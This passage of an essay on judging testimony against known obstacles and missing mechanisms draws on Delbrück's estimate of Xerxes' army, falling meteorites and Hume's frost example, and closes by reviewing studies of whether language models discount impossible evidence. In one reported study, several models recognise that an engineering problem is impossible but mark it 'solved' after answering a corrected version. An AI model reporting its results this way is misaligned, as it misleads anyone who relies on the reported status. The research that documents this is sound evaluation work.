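Loi sets three conditions for giving this extra credit. The speaker must really have made the statement, it must involve a real sacrifice that bears on reliability, and the reader must know enough about the situation to judge that sacrifice. An apparent sacrifice can be a tactic, since salespeople sometimes admit a small weakness to make the rest of the pitch more convincing. Loi adds that readers should base their idea of what a speaker would normally say on the speaker's record, not on a stereotype.

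More evidence exists on the opposite case, in which speakers have something to gain. People find research less credible when they learn that it had private funding, according to a study cited in *Under the Influence* (2026). Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compared language models with a formal account of how a rational listener would treat such speakers. In this account, a speaker chooses what to say according to

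λ × (listener's reward) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's reward)

where λ is 1 for a pure altruist and 0 for someone wholly selfish. A listener who can estimate λ and the speaker's commission can work out how likely the speaker would be to recommend a poor product.

When the scenario stated the relationship and the payment plainly, the judgements of models without step-by-step reasoning followed this account closely (correlations above 0.78), while those of reasoning models followed it less closely (0.32 to 0.72). With 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, the correlations fell below 0.2, although prompts that drew attention to the speaker's motives improved them. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

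Loi gives only two examples of testimony against interest, in which a politician appears to depart from their expected views. Both come from Claude Sonnet 4, and the model responded to them in opposite ways. It raised its rating of an argument for reforming Germany's limit on public debt from 0.65 to 0.75 when the supposed author was Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative. Its explanation was that the economic problems must be severe to have changed his mind. In another conversation, it lowered its rating of an argument for keeping the limit from 0.65 to 0.60 when the supposed author was Saskia Esken, because the argument did not fit her party's usual position. Loi's larger experiment cannot show which response is more common, because it did not include ratings of the same arguments without a named source.

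## Known obstacles and missing mechanisms

A report can start from low prior odds for two reasons, however reliable the speaker is. The event may face a known obstacle, as five million men on a mountain road would. Or it may only lack a known mechanism, as falling stones did in the eighteenth century, when nobody could say where they would have come from. People call both kinds of event impossible, but a known obstacle usually justifies far more doubt.

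All the observations that support a known obstacle to an event also count against testimony that the event happened. A missing mechanism is a gap in what people know, so how much it counts against the testimony depends on whether anyone would have filled that gap by now if the event were real.

### Testing sources against what is possible

Historians call the search for known obstacles *Sachkritik*, a German word for criticism based on the facts of the matter. Theatrum Belli's *La méthode « Delbrück-Kromayer »*, an overview of German work on ancient battles, contrasts it with source criticism, which examines where a text came from and whether it is consistent. Historians use Sachkritik to check whether population, supplies, terrain and human ability would have allowed the events in the text.

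Delbrück made the method famous but did not claim to have invented it. In the *Vorrede zur ersten Auflage* (1900), the preface to his history of warfare, he described two opposite errors. A scholar of languages may repeat a false story because he cannot see that it is materially impossible, while a practical expert may apply present-day experience to the past without noticing how much conditions have changed. Delbrück wanted historians to combine both kinds of criticism at every step, and to be no more arbitrary in rejecting reports than in accepting them.

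Delbrück judged what armies can do by recent wars with good records. He pointed out that in 1870 the Prussian general Moltke moved about 500,000 men into France with the help of nine railway lines, surfaced roads, the telegraph and a trained staff. Even so, little more than two of his ten available army corps fought on the day of the battle of Vionville. Delbrück concluded that Attila could not have led 700,000 men over the same route. Feeding an army was just as hard. When 200,000 Germans besieged Metz, 25 miles from their own border, railway wagons blocked the tracks and most of the bread baked in Berlin went mouldy before it reached them.

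According to Theatrum Belli, Delbrück also had his students form up with the long pikes of a Macedonian phalanx to measure how much space the formation needed.

The comparison with Moltke is weaker than it looks, because Attila, unlike Moltke, did not need to bring all his men to one battlefield on schedule. It shows that moving 700,000 men would have been extremely difficult. To show that an event was impossible, someone would have to name a quantity, such as road space, and show that the event would have needed far more of it than there was.

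### The length of Xerxes' column

Delbrück checked Herodotus's figure for Xerxes's army by calculating how much road the army would have filled. His 1913 lectures give only the result, that the last men would have been leaving Susa as the first reached Thermopylae. Flash of Steel's *Gamer's Bookshelf* (2006), a blog post about his longer history, quotes the working. A German army corps of 30,000 men took up about 14 miles of road without its supply train. Herodotus's army, with its servants, came to 4,200,000 people, 140 times as many, so its column would have been about 2,000 miles long.

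The figure of 4,200,000 does not match Herodotus's total of 5,283,220. A good explanation is that his total includes the fleet, whose crews did not march. On land he counted 1,700,000 infantry, 80,000 cavalry and 20,000 men with chariots and camels, and he added 300,000 troops from the European peoples along the way. That makes 2,100,000 soldiers, and doubling this to allow for servants gives exactly 4,200,000. The lectures use a third figure, 5,100,000, which matches neither sum and may be a slip.

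The choice of total hardly affects the conclusion, as the table shows. Every row uses Delbrück's spacing.

| Who is in the column | People | Length of the column |
|---|---|---|
| Herodotus's whole force, including the fleet | 5,283,220 | 2,465 miles |
| The figure in Delbrück's lectures | 5,100,000 | 2,380 miles |
| Soldiers and servants on land | 4,200,000 | 1,960 miles |
| Soldiers on land only | 2,100,000 | 980 miles |
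| Ctesias's figure | 800,000 | 373 miles |
| An army of 40,000 | 40,000 | 19 miles |

The spacing is reasonable. Before the First World War, a British infantry brigade of 4,000 men took up a little over two miles of road, almost the same density. If anything, Delbrück was generous to Herodotus, because he left out the wagons. Book and Sword summarizes a study by the retired general Robert von Fischer, who reckoned that 10,000 infantry, 2,000 cavalry and 700 carts would fill at least 21 kilometres (13 miles) of road, about a day's march. He estimated that Herodotus's army would have stretched for at least 4,000 kilometres on a single road, and that its rear would have needed seven months to reach where its front stood.

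The picture of the last men leaving Susa is less accurate than the arithmetic. In Herodotus's account, the army gathered and wintered in Asia Minor before marching on Greece, so it never formed one line from Susa to Thermopylae. The comparison is still useful for conveying the length of the column.

The calculation also assumes a single column, but Herodotus wrote that the army marched in three between Doriscus and Acanthus, in northern Greece, with one third along the coast, one third further inland and one third between them. Each column would still have been about 650 miles long and would have taken some 50 days to pass any given point. To fit the whole force into one day's march, Xerxes would have needed about 150 parallel roads. The conclusion therefore holds even if the calculation is wrong by a factor of ten.

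Herodotus also wrote that the army took seven days and nights to cross the Hellespont, the strait between Asia and Europe, on bridges made of ships, which allows another check. At Delbrück's spacing, the 1,800,000 soldiers from Asia would have formed a column 840 miles long. To cross in 168 hours, they would have had to move at five miles an hour without stopping, which is faster than people walk. This check is much weaker than the first, because they could have crossed at a comfortable pace if the bridge was wide enough for twice as many men abreast. An army of 40,000 would have needed only about six hours, so the seven days are probably an exaggeration too, unless the baggage caused enormous delays.

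Herodotus also worked out how much grain the army needed. At one ration per person, he got 110,340 medimni a day (the translator corrects his division to about 110,067), or more than 4,000 tonnes. He remarked that he was less surprised that rivers ran dry than that the food lasted. Supplying that much grain was a serious obstacle to his figure for the army's size, but he treated it as one more marvel.

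### Other ancient writers and other calculations

The other ancient figures do not make Herodotus's millions credible. They differ too much to all be copies of Herodotus, but reports can disagree and still share a cause. Isocrates's total is close to Herodotus's but his count of fighters is far lower, so he may have taken the total from the same tradition and the rest from elsewhere. Ctesias could have had separate information from the Persian court, but even his army would have formed a column 373 miles long, not counting servants.

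One possible common source is three Greek spies whom the Persians caught at Sardis. Livius' *Herodotus, bk 7, logos 21*, a commentary, suggests that Herodotus's list of the army's contingents goes back to them. Xerxes spared them and had his guards show them the whole army, hoping that their report would frighten the Greeks into surrender. If the commentary is right, the list rests on witnesses who saw the army, but on a tour arranged by someone who wanted it to look as large as possible.

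Another theory, described in a blog post by elektratig (2008), is that the Greeks may have misunderstood a word and mistaken Persian units of 1,000 men for units of 10,000. Dividing by ten would reduce the infantry to 170,000. This mistake would have affected every figure in Herodotus's list, so the number of contingents he itemized doesn't make the total more credible. The post also quotes the historian Michael Flower, who apparently rejects this explanation but agrees that Xerxes could not have led even a quarter of the force Herodotus described.

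The arguments against Herodotus are not independent of one another either. The *Spectator*'s 1914 review of Delbrück's lectures repeats the calculation with the figure of 5,100,000. Theatrum Belli says the head of the column would have reached Athens before the tail left Asia. These are versions of the same argument, so an AI research assistant that found them all would have only one refutation.

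Other calculations do add some evidence. The British general Frederick Maurice walked the route near the Hellespont and estimated how many people and animals its water and roads could support. Book and Sword reports that he set the limit at 150,000 soldiers, 60,000 non-combatants and 75,000 animals. Maurice could be right about water even if Delbrück was wrong about road space. However, both relied on Herodotus for the route, so their arguments are not fully independent either.

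### From what could not happen to what did

Sachkritik is much better at ruling out numbers than at supplying them. Maurice's limit was 150,000 soldiers, while von Fischer thought 40,000 was more likely. According to the Iran Chamber Society's history of the Persian wars, Delbrück allowed at most 55,000 fighting men in 1887. By 1913, he had lowered this to 20,000 to 25,000 and believed the Greeks had outnumbered the Persians. All three rejected the millions, but their figures differ by a factor of seven.

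Delbrück based his low estimate of the size of Xerxes' army partly on its failure to advance from Athens to Megara, an important town twenty miles away. The Persians stayed in Athens for perhaps two weeks, and he thought the only possible reason they didn't advance was that they had too few men to hold both places.

The *Spectator*'s reviewer answered Delbrück with a case he knew well. In 1897 an Anglo-Egyptian army in Sudan depended on about 220 miles of railway that it could not properly guard. The Sudanese leaders at Khartoum had a large and very mobile army and could easily have sent raiders to destroy the line, but they never did. A later historian using Delbrück's reasoning would conclude that they were too weak, whereas the reviewer blamed overconfidence and poor judgement. Xerxes may also have had reasons that nobody recorded.

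Delbrück's column calculation concerns what an army can do, and no commander's decision could shorten a 2,000-mile column by much. His argument about Megara depends on the commander acting sensibly, which commanders often fail to do.

In a 1920 lecture, published as *On the Possibility of Reconstructing Marathon and Other Ancient Battles* (1964), the historian N. Whatley raised broader doubts about how far anyone could reconstruct an ancient battle with finality and whether the usual methods were sound. In a passage reproduced in Laudator Temporis Acti's *The Fog of War* (2022), he observed that many things happen at once in a battle, that the participants are too agitated to judge proportions, and that nobody can know what is happening everywhere. Even an honest veteran's account would therefore be patchy, and a historian who fills the gaps by reasoning has little to check the result against.

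Whatley discussed five aids to reconstruction, including geography, general principles of strategy, and logic, which he thought useful mainly for ruling out impossibilities. He thought the most neglected aid was a thorough study of the armies' weapons, recruitment, organization and officers. Stronk (2021), writing on Marathon, quotes his view that topography "gives good negative results" but helps only to a limited degree with positive ones. The estimates of Xerxes' army fit that view closely.

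Alfred Burne, a British officer who wrote about medieval battles in the mid-twentieth century, was more confident. He started from the undisputed facts, imagined himself in each commander's place and asked what he would have done. He then compared the answer with the surviving records. He called this method "inherent military probability". Its obvious weakness is that a medieval commander may not have thought like a twentieth-century officer. One critic who re-examined the 1424 battle of Verneuil dismissed Burne's account as fiction and tried instead to recover how the participants saw the fighting.

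Burne's kind of probability can still serve as a prior, but only a mild one. Suppose commanders take the sensible course four times in five. A report that one of them did something foolish then starts at odds of 1 to 4, and a single witness with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises those odds to 5 to 1. A historian who rejects such a report because no competent general would have acted that way is being dismissive. The same witness could hardly make a report of an army 2,000 miles long credible, because its prior odds are far lower.

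Delbrück recognised the danger in other people's work. According to Theatrum Belli, he quarrelled with the historian Johannes Kromayer over the battle of Sellasia, fought in Greece in 222 BC. Kromayer had visited the site, and Delbrück conceded that his survey corrected a mistake about the terrain. But Kromayer also compared the Spartan position with an Austrian one of 1866, and Delbrück objected that a position suited to rifles may be useless to men with spears. Delbrück's own preface describes this error as one that practical experts make. Critics have also accused Delbrück of being arbitrary, because he accepted high figures for the battle of Cannae but stubbornly rejected those for medieval armies.

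### The prince who doubted frost

A listener who knows of no mechanism for a claim is in a different position from one who knows of an obstacle to it. The standard example is Hume's Indian prince, who had never seen frost and refused to believe the first reports of it. Hume thought that the prince "reasoned justly" and that it should have taken very strong testimony to convince him. John Locke had told a similar story, in which the king of Siam believed everything a Dutch ambassador told him until the ambassador said that water in Holland could become hard enough to bear an elephant.

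The example is awkward for Hume because, as Millican explains, it suggests that his argument would have people reject all testimony about surprising new phenomena, which would make scientific progress impossible. In a footnote, Hume tried to avoid this by treating frost as extraordinary for the prince rather than miraculous. The prince had never been anywhere cold, so his experience could not show that water stays liquid there. Hume said that frost did not conform to the prince's experience but was not contrary to it either.

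This is close to the distinction between a missing mechanism and a known obstacle. The prince had seen water in one range of temperatures, and the report was about another. He knew of nothing that would stop water from hardening in the cold, and he had probably seen melted butter do so. He was right to want more than one traveller's word, because travellers invent things. But if several travellers who did not know each other had described ice in the same way, continuing to reject the report would have been dismissive, because he would have been treating a lack of relevant experience as extensive experience against it.

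A calculation shows how much a missing mechanism should count. Let k be the probability that people would know the mechanism by now if events of this kind really happened. If such events never happen, there is no mechanism to know. Discovering that nobody can explain the event therefore multiplies its odds by

1 − k

If k is one half, the missing mechanism halves the odds, and one decent witness can easily make up for that. If k is 0.999, it divides the odds by a thousand. A missing mechanism can thus count as heavily against a claim as an obstacle, but only in a field explored so thoroughly that people would almost certainly have found the explanation if there were one. The prince knew nothing about cold climates, so he should have given k a low value.

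### Stones from the sky

For much of the eighteenth century, educated Europeans doubted that stones fell from the sky, although country people kept reporting it. In 1768, villagers at Lucé, in France, said they had seen one fall. The chemist Antoine Lavoisier and two colleagues examined the stone for the Academy of Sciences and concluded that it was probably an ordinary stone that lightning had struck on the ground.

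Gravity makes stones fall, so the reports did not conflict with any law of nature, but nobody knew how the stones could have got up there. Many scholars believed that the space between the planets was empty apart from comets, but they had not observed it to be empty of small objects. Astronomers found the first asteroid only in 1801. In the terms used above, k was low. The doubters had treated an assumption about space as a known obstacle.

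The German physicist Ernst Chladni took the witnesses more seriously. In 1794 he published a short book comparing reports of fireballs and falling masses from different countries and centuries. He argued that the reports agreed too well to be inventions and that the objects came from space. In 1802 the English chemist Edward Howard reported that stones said to have fallen in England, Italy, Bohemia and India resembled each other and contained metal with nickel. Villagers so far apart could hardly have coordinated their stories, and none of them could have known about the nickel.

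On 26 April 1803, about three thousand stones fell around the town of L'Aigle in Normandy. The French government sent the young physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot to investigate. He began by questioning people in distant towns, who had seen a fireball or heard explosions, and then worked his way towards L'Aigle. There he interviewed residents of different villages and occupations. He also mapped the stones, which lay in an oval about ten kilometres long, and found that they resembled neither the local rocks nor the waste from local ironworks.

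Biot's inquiry addressed most of the ways the reports could have been false. A hoax might have fooled one village, but it would not have produced a fireball over towns many miles away, or thousands of similar stones spread over an oval area. The physical evidence did not depend on anyone's honesty. His report convinced most of the remaining doubters.

Strong testimony and physical evidence established that stones fell from the sky while scientists still disagreed about where they came from. Laplace had suggested that volcanoes on the moon might have thrown them out, others thought they formed in the atmosphere, and Chladni's explanation, that they came from space, took decades to prevail. It is hard to imagine scholars accepting a claim that faces a known obstacle without resolving it. If someone proved that millions of Persians had reached Thermopylae, historians would first have to find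 out what was wrong with the road, water and food calculations.

### The sun on the sailors' right

The least believable detail in a report of a Phoenician voyage round Africa later became the best evidence for the voyage. According to Herodotus, the Egyptian king Necho sent Phoenician sailors down the Red Sea in about 600 BC. They stopped each autumn to sow and harvest grain, and in the third year they returned through the Strait of Gibraltar. Herodotus recorded, but did not believe, their claim that they had the sun on their right while sailing round Africa.

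In the Mediterranean, the midday sun is always in the south, so a ship sailing west has it on the left. South of the tropics, the midday sun is in the north, so a ship sailing west around the tip of Africa has it on the right. Herodotus had no explanation for such a change. He had spent his life in northern latitudes, seeing the midday sun in the south, which put him in much the same position as the prince.

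The detail now has a high likelihood ratio. Sailors who had rounded Africa would have seen the sun on that side, while someone inventing the voyage had little reason to add a claim that made listeners doubt the rest. Herodotus probably didn't invent the detail himself, since he didn't believe it.

The report of a midday sun in the north is strong evidence that somebody sailed far to the south, but weaker evidence that they came back by way of Gibraltar, and some historians still doubt that they did. The Tropic of Cancer crosses the Red Sea, and anyone who sails south of it will see the midday sun in the north for part of the year. A crew that went some way down the East African coast and turned back could therefore have brought home the same observation.

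### How sure a calculation of impossibility can be

A known obstacle should count against a claim only if the argument behind it is sound, and sometimes it is not. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated from the Earth's loss of heat that its crust had solidified between 20 and 400 million years ago. He later favoured a figure near the lower end. Geologists believed that the rocks had needed much longer to form, and Kelvin's result was a known obstacle to their view. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Kelvin's mathematics was good, but he had wrongly assumed that heat travelled through a solid interior by conduction alone and that nothing inside the Earth produced more.

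Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg drew out the general consequence in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper about very small risks. One of their examples was the argument that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could not cause a catastrophe. When an argument gives an event an extremely low probability, the chance that the argument itself is flawed may be much larger. The full probability of the event is

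P(event) = P(event | sound) × P(sound) + P(event | flawed) × P(flawed)

where "sound" and "flawed" refer to the argument. The flaw may lie in the underlying theory, in the simplified model of the situation or in the calculation. Delbrück's argument could have gone wrong in each of these ways. He might have misunderstood how marching columns work, wrongly assumed a single road, or used the wrong total.

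Suppose an argument shows that an event is impossible, but there is a 1% chance that its premises are wrong. If they are wrong, there is a 10% chance that the event happened. If they are right, it did not happen, so its prior probability is 0.10 × 0.01, or 0.1%. Making the argument's calculations more precise cannot lower this probability, because the remaining doubt concerns the premises.

Good testimony can make a claim probable even if it starts at a floor of 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999. One witness with a likelihood ratio of 99 raises the odds to about 1 to 10, a probability of 9%. A second, independent witness of the same quality raises them to about 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%.

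The reports also raise the chance that the argument is flawed from 1% to about 91%, because the event could have happened only if a premise was wrong. Someone who accepts that the event happened therefore has to reject the argument, and should look for the faulty premise. If a careful search finds none, that is a reason to trust the witnesses less.

The result is sensitive to both assumptions about error. If the chance of wrong premises is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, the floor falls to 1 in 100,000, and the same two witnesses raise the report's probability to only about 9%. If the chance of wrong premises stays at 1 in 100 but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that one deception misled both witnesses, the probability is about 47%. A fair judgement therefore has to consider both doubt about the argument, which makes the report more probable, and doubt about the witnesses' independence, which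 makes it less probable.

None of this makes Herodotus's millions much more probable. For his figure to be right, Delbrück's premises would have to be wrong by a factor of about a hundred, and Maurice's estimate of the water supply would have to be badly wrong too, so the floor on its probability is very low. More importantly, the floor is only the probability before the testimony is counted, and the Greek testimony has a likelihood ratio not far above 1. Even with a generous floor of 0.1%, a ratio of 2 would raise the probability only to about 0.2%.

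Critics can check a known obstacle differently from a missing mechanism, so Kelvin's mistake does not show that the two are equally unreliable. They can list the obstacle's premises and test each one, as the engineer John Perry did in 1895 when he questioned Kelvin's assumption about conduction. People who doubted falling stones had no such list, only the fact that they could not think of an explanation. An obstacle whose premises have survived such testing deserves more weight than a missing mechanism in a field that few people have explored. An untested calculation may deserve less weight than its precise figures suggest.

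### Why famous vindications mislead

People retell the stories of frost, falling stones and the northern sun because the doubters were wrong, so these stories are a poor guide to how often strange reports turn out to be true.

Suppose that out of a thousand reports with no known mechanism, ten are true and 990 are false. Later writers retell five of the true reports, as warnings against closed-mindedness, but only one of the false ones. Readers who took their prior from these books would be far too credulous, because they would expect five in six such reports to be true when the actual rate is one in a hundred.

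Collections of exposed frauds can mislead in the opposite direction. A fair estimate would need a list of strange reports compiled before anyone knew which were true. Ancient records of omens come close, because officials collected the reports at the time. The Roman historian Livy repeatedly mentions showers of stones, some of which may have been real meteorite falls. He also lists showers of blood and flesh, and cattle that spoke.

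## Whether models use the implausibility they detect

Noticing that a claim is impossible improves a model's judgement only if the model then gives the claim less weight. Language models can notice a problem without adjusting for it. For example, Krishna and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 could recognize that two papers came from one trial and still count them as two trials. Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether this also happens with impossible numbers in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, using six models and more than a million trials.

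### An impossible number in a workplace chat

In each trial, a model read a chat thread in which four sources disagreed about a number, and then gave its own estimate. In one scenario, an investment team wants to know a company's customer retention rate. A senior partner guesses 85%, a bank's report gives 82%, and one of the company's business customers says 80%. The team's analyst, who has data on 2,400 accounts, says 49%. The other scenarios concerned the return on an advertising campaign and the share of a county's population with a disease.

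Pradhan and Goley varied how the analyst supported the number. In some versions, the analyst gave only the number. In others, the analyst described a suitable method, with valid statistics, impossible statistics or no statistics. In the rest, the analyst used technical jargon that did not fit the task.

The clearest impossibility was a confidence interval, a range that expresses how uncertain an estimate from a sample is. When the analyst's figure was 75%, the valid version gave a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78%. The impossible version gave 74.97% to 75.03%, which is only 0.06 percentage points wide. The standard error of a proportion of 75% in a sample of 2,400 is

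√(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.0088

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%. The reported interval is nearly 60 times too narrow. Because intervals shrink only with the square root of the sample size, the analyst would have needed about eight million accounts to get one that narrow. Herodotus's count of exactly 2,641,610 fighting men is similarly suspicious because nobody could have counted such an army to the nearest ten.

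An index measured how far the model followed the analyst:

index = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

The index is 0 if the model's estimate equals the other sources' average and 1 if it equals the analyst's figure. In the example, the other sources average 82.3%, so an estimate of 55% gives an index of 0.82.

### How much the impossible figures counted

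The researchers first showed each model the analyst's message alone and asked for a statistical review. The models named the impossible interval in 95 to 100% of these reviews. In the disease scenario, the analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between sewage measurements and clinical data, which are both too noisy to match so closely. Five of the six models named this flaw in 75 to 97% of reviews, and GPT-5.4 did so in 20%.

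The advertising flaw was much harder to spot. The analyst had divided 14 regions into two groups of seven and reported a p-value of 0.00003, meaning chance alone would produce a result that strong three times in 100,000. But there are only 3,432 ways to divide the regions, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. No model named this flaw in more than 23% of reviews.

In the full thread, where the analyst disagreed with everyone else, adding valid statistics to a description of the method moved the models' estimates further towards the analyst's. Adding impossible statistics produced about 74% of that additional shift. Pradhan and Goley argue that impossible statistics deserve no more trust than no statistics at all. Even that standard is lenient, because an analyst who reports an impossible interval may have been careless elsewhere or made up the whole analysis.

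The 74% is an average over three very different scenarios. For two of them, the table gives the analyst's share of the total influence on each model's estimates. A share of 25% would mean all four sources counted equally.

| Model | Customers: no statistics | Customers: valid | Customers: impossible | Disease: no statistics | Disease: valid | Disease: impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
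| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% | 51% | 62% | 68% |
| OLMo 3.1 (32B) | 35% | 65% | 51% | 74% | 90% | 95% |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 33% | 44% | 40% | 55% | 63% | 65% |

With the impossible interval, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 gave the analyst almost exactly the same influence as with no statistics. They therefore met Pradhan and Goley's standard in the scenario with the most obvious flaw. When the researchers asked which source was most credible instead of requesting an estimate, Opus chose the analyst 94% of the time with no statistics but only 52% of the time with the impossible interval.

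The disease scenario is better evidence that models fail to use what they can detect. All six models gave the analyst more influence when the correlation was impossible than when it was valid, although five could usually name the flaw in a review. They may have credited the impossible correlation because a higher correlation normally means better evidence. However, the models found fault with every claim they reviewed, including the valid ones, so some of their success as reviewers may reflect a habit of listing every possible objection. In the advertising scenario, most models missed the error even as reviewers, so they seem to have trusted the figure mainly because they had not detected the flaw.

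Models handled unsuitable methods much better. An analyst who used jargon that did not fit the task had little more influence than one who gave only a number. But the models almost ignored conflicts of interest. Conflicts disclosed in the thread moved the index by only 0.018 on average, compared with 0.445 for a suitable method with valid statistics.

### Doubts that did not change the estimate

Five of the models showed their reasoning. In the customer scenario, they questioned the impossible interval in 12 to 29% of cases, and in 48 to 77% of those cases they endorsed the analyst anyway. In the other two scenarios, they questioned the figures in less than 7% of cases. These rates are rough because another model classified the reasoning, and a human who checked 100 of its classifications disagreed with 19 of them on whether the figure had been questioned.

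In one case, Sonnet 4.5 called the 0.06-point interval suspicious but still estimated 52 to 55%, close to the analyst's 49%. Staying close to the analyst may be reasonable, since the interval could be a slip in the write-up and data on 2,400 accounts may still be better evidence than a partner's guess. A careful reader might keep the analyst's estimate but treat it as much less certain. Opus 4.5's reasoning in a disease case is harder to defend. It suggested that the correlation of 0.97 might be a statistical artefact, then cited the same correlation as a reason to trust the analyst.

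Pradhan and Goley also used probes to study the internal workings of Qwen and OLMo, the two open-weight models. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a particular fact, such as whether a statistic is valid, from the lists of numbers that a model's layers produce as it processes text. They trained each probe on one scenario and tested it on another, so that it could not succeed just by recognizing particular words. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

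Probes for whether the method suited the task scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo, while probes for whether the statistics were possible scored only 0.52 and 0.56. When the models read the analyst's claim alone, the statistics probes scored 0.87 and 0.88. These averages also count consistently wrong probes as successful, because those probes still respond to the difference. The models therefore seem to have lost a general signal of statistical validity when the claim appeared among others. A probe trained and tested within the customer scenario still scored 0.995 in OLMo, so some relevant information remained, though that probe may have picked up only the extra decimal places in the impossible interval.

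Pradhan and Goley suggest that models learn this habit because the statistics in published texts are nearly always consistent, which leaves little reason to check them. They compared versions of OLMo from four stages of its later training. From the first stage to the last, the gap in the index between suitable and unsuitable methods grew from 0.44 to 0.61, while the gap between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06.

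### What a checklist changed

The researchers then tried to get the models to use their statistical knowledge. Telling the models to think critically made almost no difference. In a stronger prompt, the researchers listed the checks to make, including whether each interval was consistent with its sample size, and told the models to give less weight to any source that failed. The table shows the index with and without this checklist, averaged over the three scenarios.

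| Model | Impossible statistics: no checklist | Impossible: checklist | Valid statistics: no checklist | Valid: checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| OLMo 3.1 (32B) | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

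With the checklist, Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 trusted impossible statistics much less, but they also trusted valid ones less. OLMo and Qwen trusted both more. Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting makes models more sceptical in general instead of better at telling valid statistics from impossible ones.

Their figures support the milder conclusion that the prompts helped the models tell valid statistics from impossible ones, but also made them trust good evidence somewhat less. Discernment depends on the gap between valid and impossible statistics, and the checklist widened that gap in all six models, from 0.01 to 0.22 in Opus. A simpler instruction to check each source's statistics for consistency did nearly as well for Opus, lowering the index from 0.67 to 0.43 for impossible statistics and only from 0.68 to 0.63 for valid ones.

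### Physical impossibilities and newer models

Spotting a statistical impossibility is a different test from spotting an army too large for its road, because it depends on the rules of sampling rather than on facts about the world. The models tested are also no longer the strongest available, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on newer ones. Two related tests cover other kinds of impossibility, but neither requires a model to weigh conflicting sources.

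Peter Gostev's BullshitBench, described on the website of the AI ranking platform Arena, contains 100 questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. Three models grade each answer by whether it clearly rejects the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of the questions, the best result among the 88 configurations tested. The best results for other developers' models included 78% for Qwen 3.5 and 48% for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, while GPT-4o-mini scored 2%. Longer reasoning did not reliably improve results, and it worsened them in several model families. Arena suggests that training in reasoning teaches models to try to solve whatever problem they receive.

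Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three graders, which may have favoured it. A more basic weakness is that every question is nonsense, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*, avoided this weakness by writing 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a valid version and a version made physically impossible by changing a single value or assumption. In one impossible version, a beam rests on a bed that can push up but cannot pull down. The loads must lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm, but a gauge shows that the end moved down by 2.84 mm. The gauge reading is testimony that conflicts with a known obstacle.

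The 14 models had to end each answer with "solved" or "cannot solve", and nothing warned them that a problem might be flawed. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems. Older models did far worse. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7 and Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 2. Skill at mechanics did not fully explain the difference. Opus 4.8 solved 19 of a separate set of 25 valid problems and GPT-5.5 solved only 16, but GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the impossible problems, compared with 7 for Opus 4.8.

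Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 failed to reject a total of 12 impossible problems. They pointed out what was wrong with the problem every time, but in 11 cases they then solved a corrected version and marked the original as solved. In the beam problem, for example, Fable 5.1 pointed out that the gauge reading contradicted the mechanics, set the reading aside and calculated the lift correctly. An engineer would learn of the contradiction by reading the whole answer, but a program that read only the final status would miss it. The older Claude Sonnet 5 made a worse mistake by treating the reading as proof that the end of the beam had stayed down.

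These failures depended partly on how the models had to report their conclusions. When Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, Opus 5 went from rejecting 12 problems to rejecting all 30, and Opus 4.8 from 9 to 30. But Opus 4.8 then solved only 19 of the valid versions instead of 24. Opus 5 had also rejected between 23 and 29 of the same problems in three earlier runs with the original wording, and the researchers could not tell why it later rejected only 12.

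### Why a model's own errors persuade it

A sense of plausibility can also influence a model without any explicit check. To measure this, Kawada and Kellis had each model solve each arithmetic problem 48 times to find its most common wrong answer. They then supplied that answer as evidence in some trials and a different wrong answer in others, matching the two for error size and for whether the last digit was right.

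Each of the nine models accepted its own usual mistake more often than it accepted the matched alternatives. Gemma-4-31B accepted its usual mistake 65% of the time, compared with 6% for the alternatives. The two largest Llama models accepted theirs 99% of the time, compared with 63 to 66% for the alternatives. More generally, the higher the probability a model had assigned to a wrong answer beforehand, the more likely it was to adopt that answer.

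Prior beliefs should have this kind of influence under Bayes' rule, even though these models gave their priors too little weight overall. The influence becomes dangerous when a source makes the same mistakes as the model. For example, a model that learned Herodotus's figure of millions in training would find a web page repeating it more credible.

Kawada and Kellis also examined whether a quick check of the last digit influenced the models. In their example, 4 × 28 + 15 = 127, the answer must end in 7 because 4 × 8 + 5 is 37. This check shows that a calculator result of 138 is wrong, but it would miss an incorrect result of 137. Of the six models with full results on this question, only three showed consistent signs of using the last digit beyond its effect on how probable they had initially found the answer.

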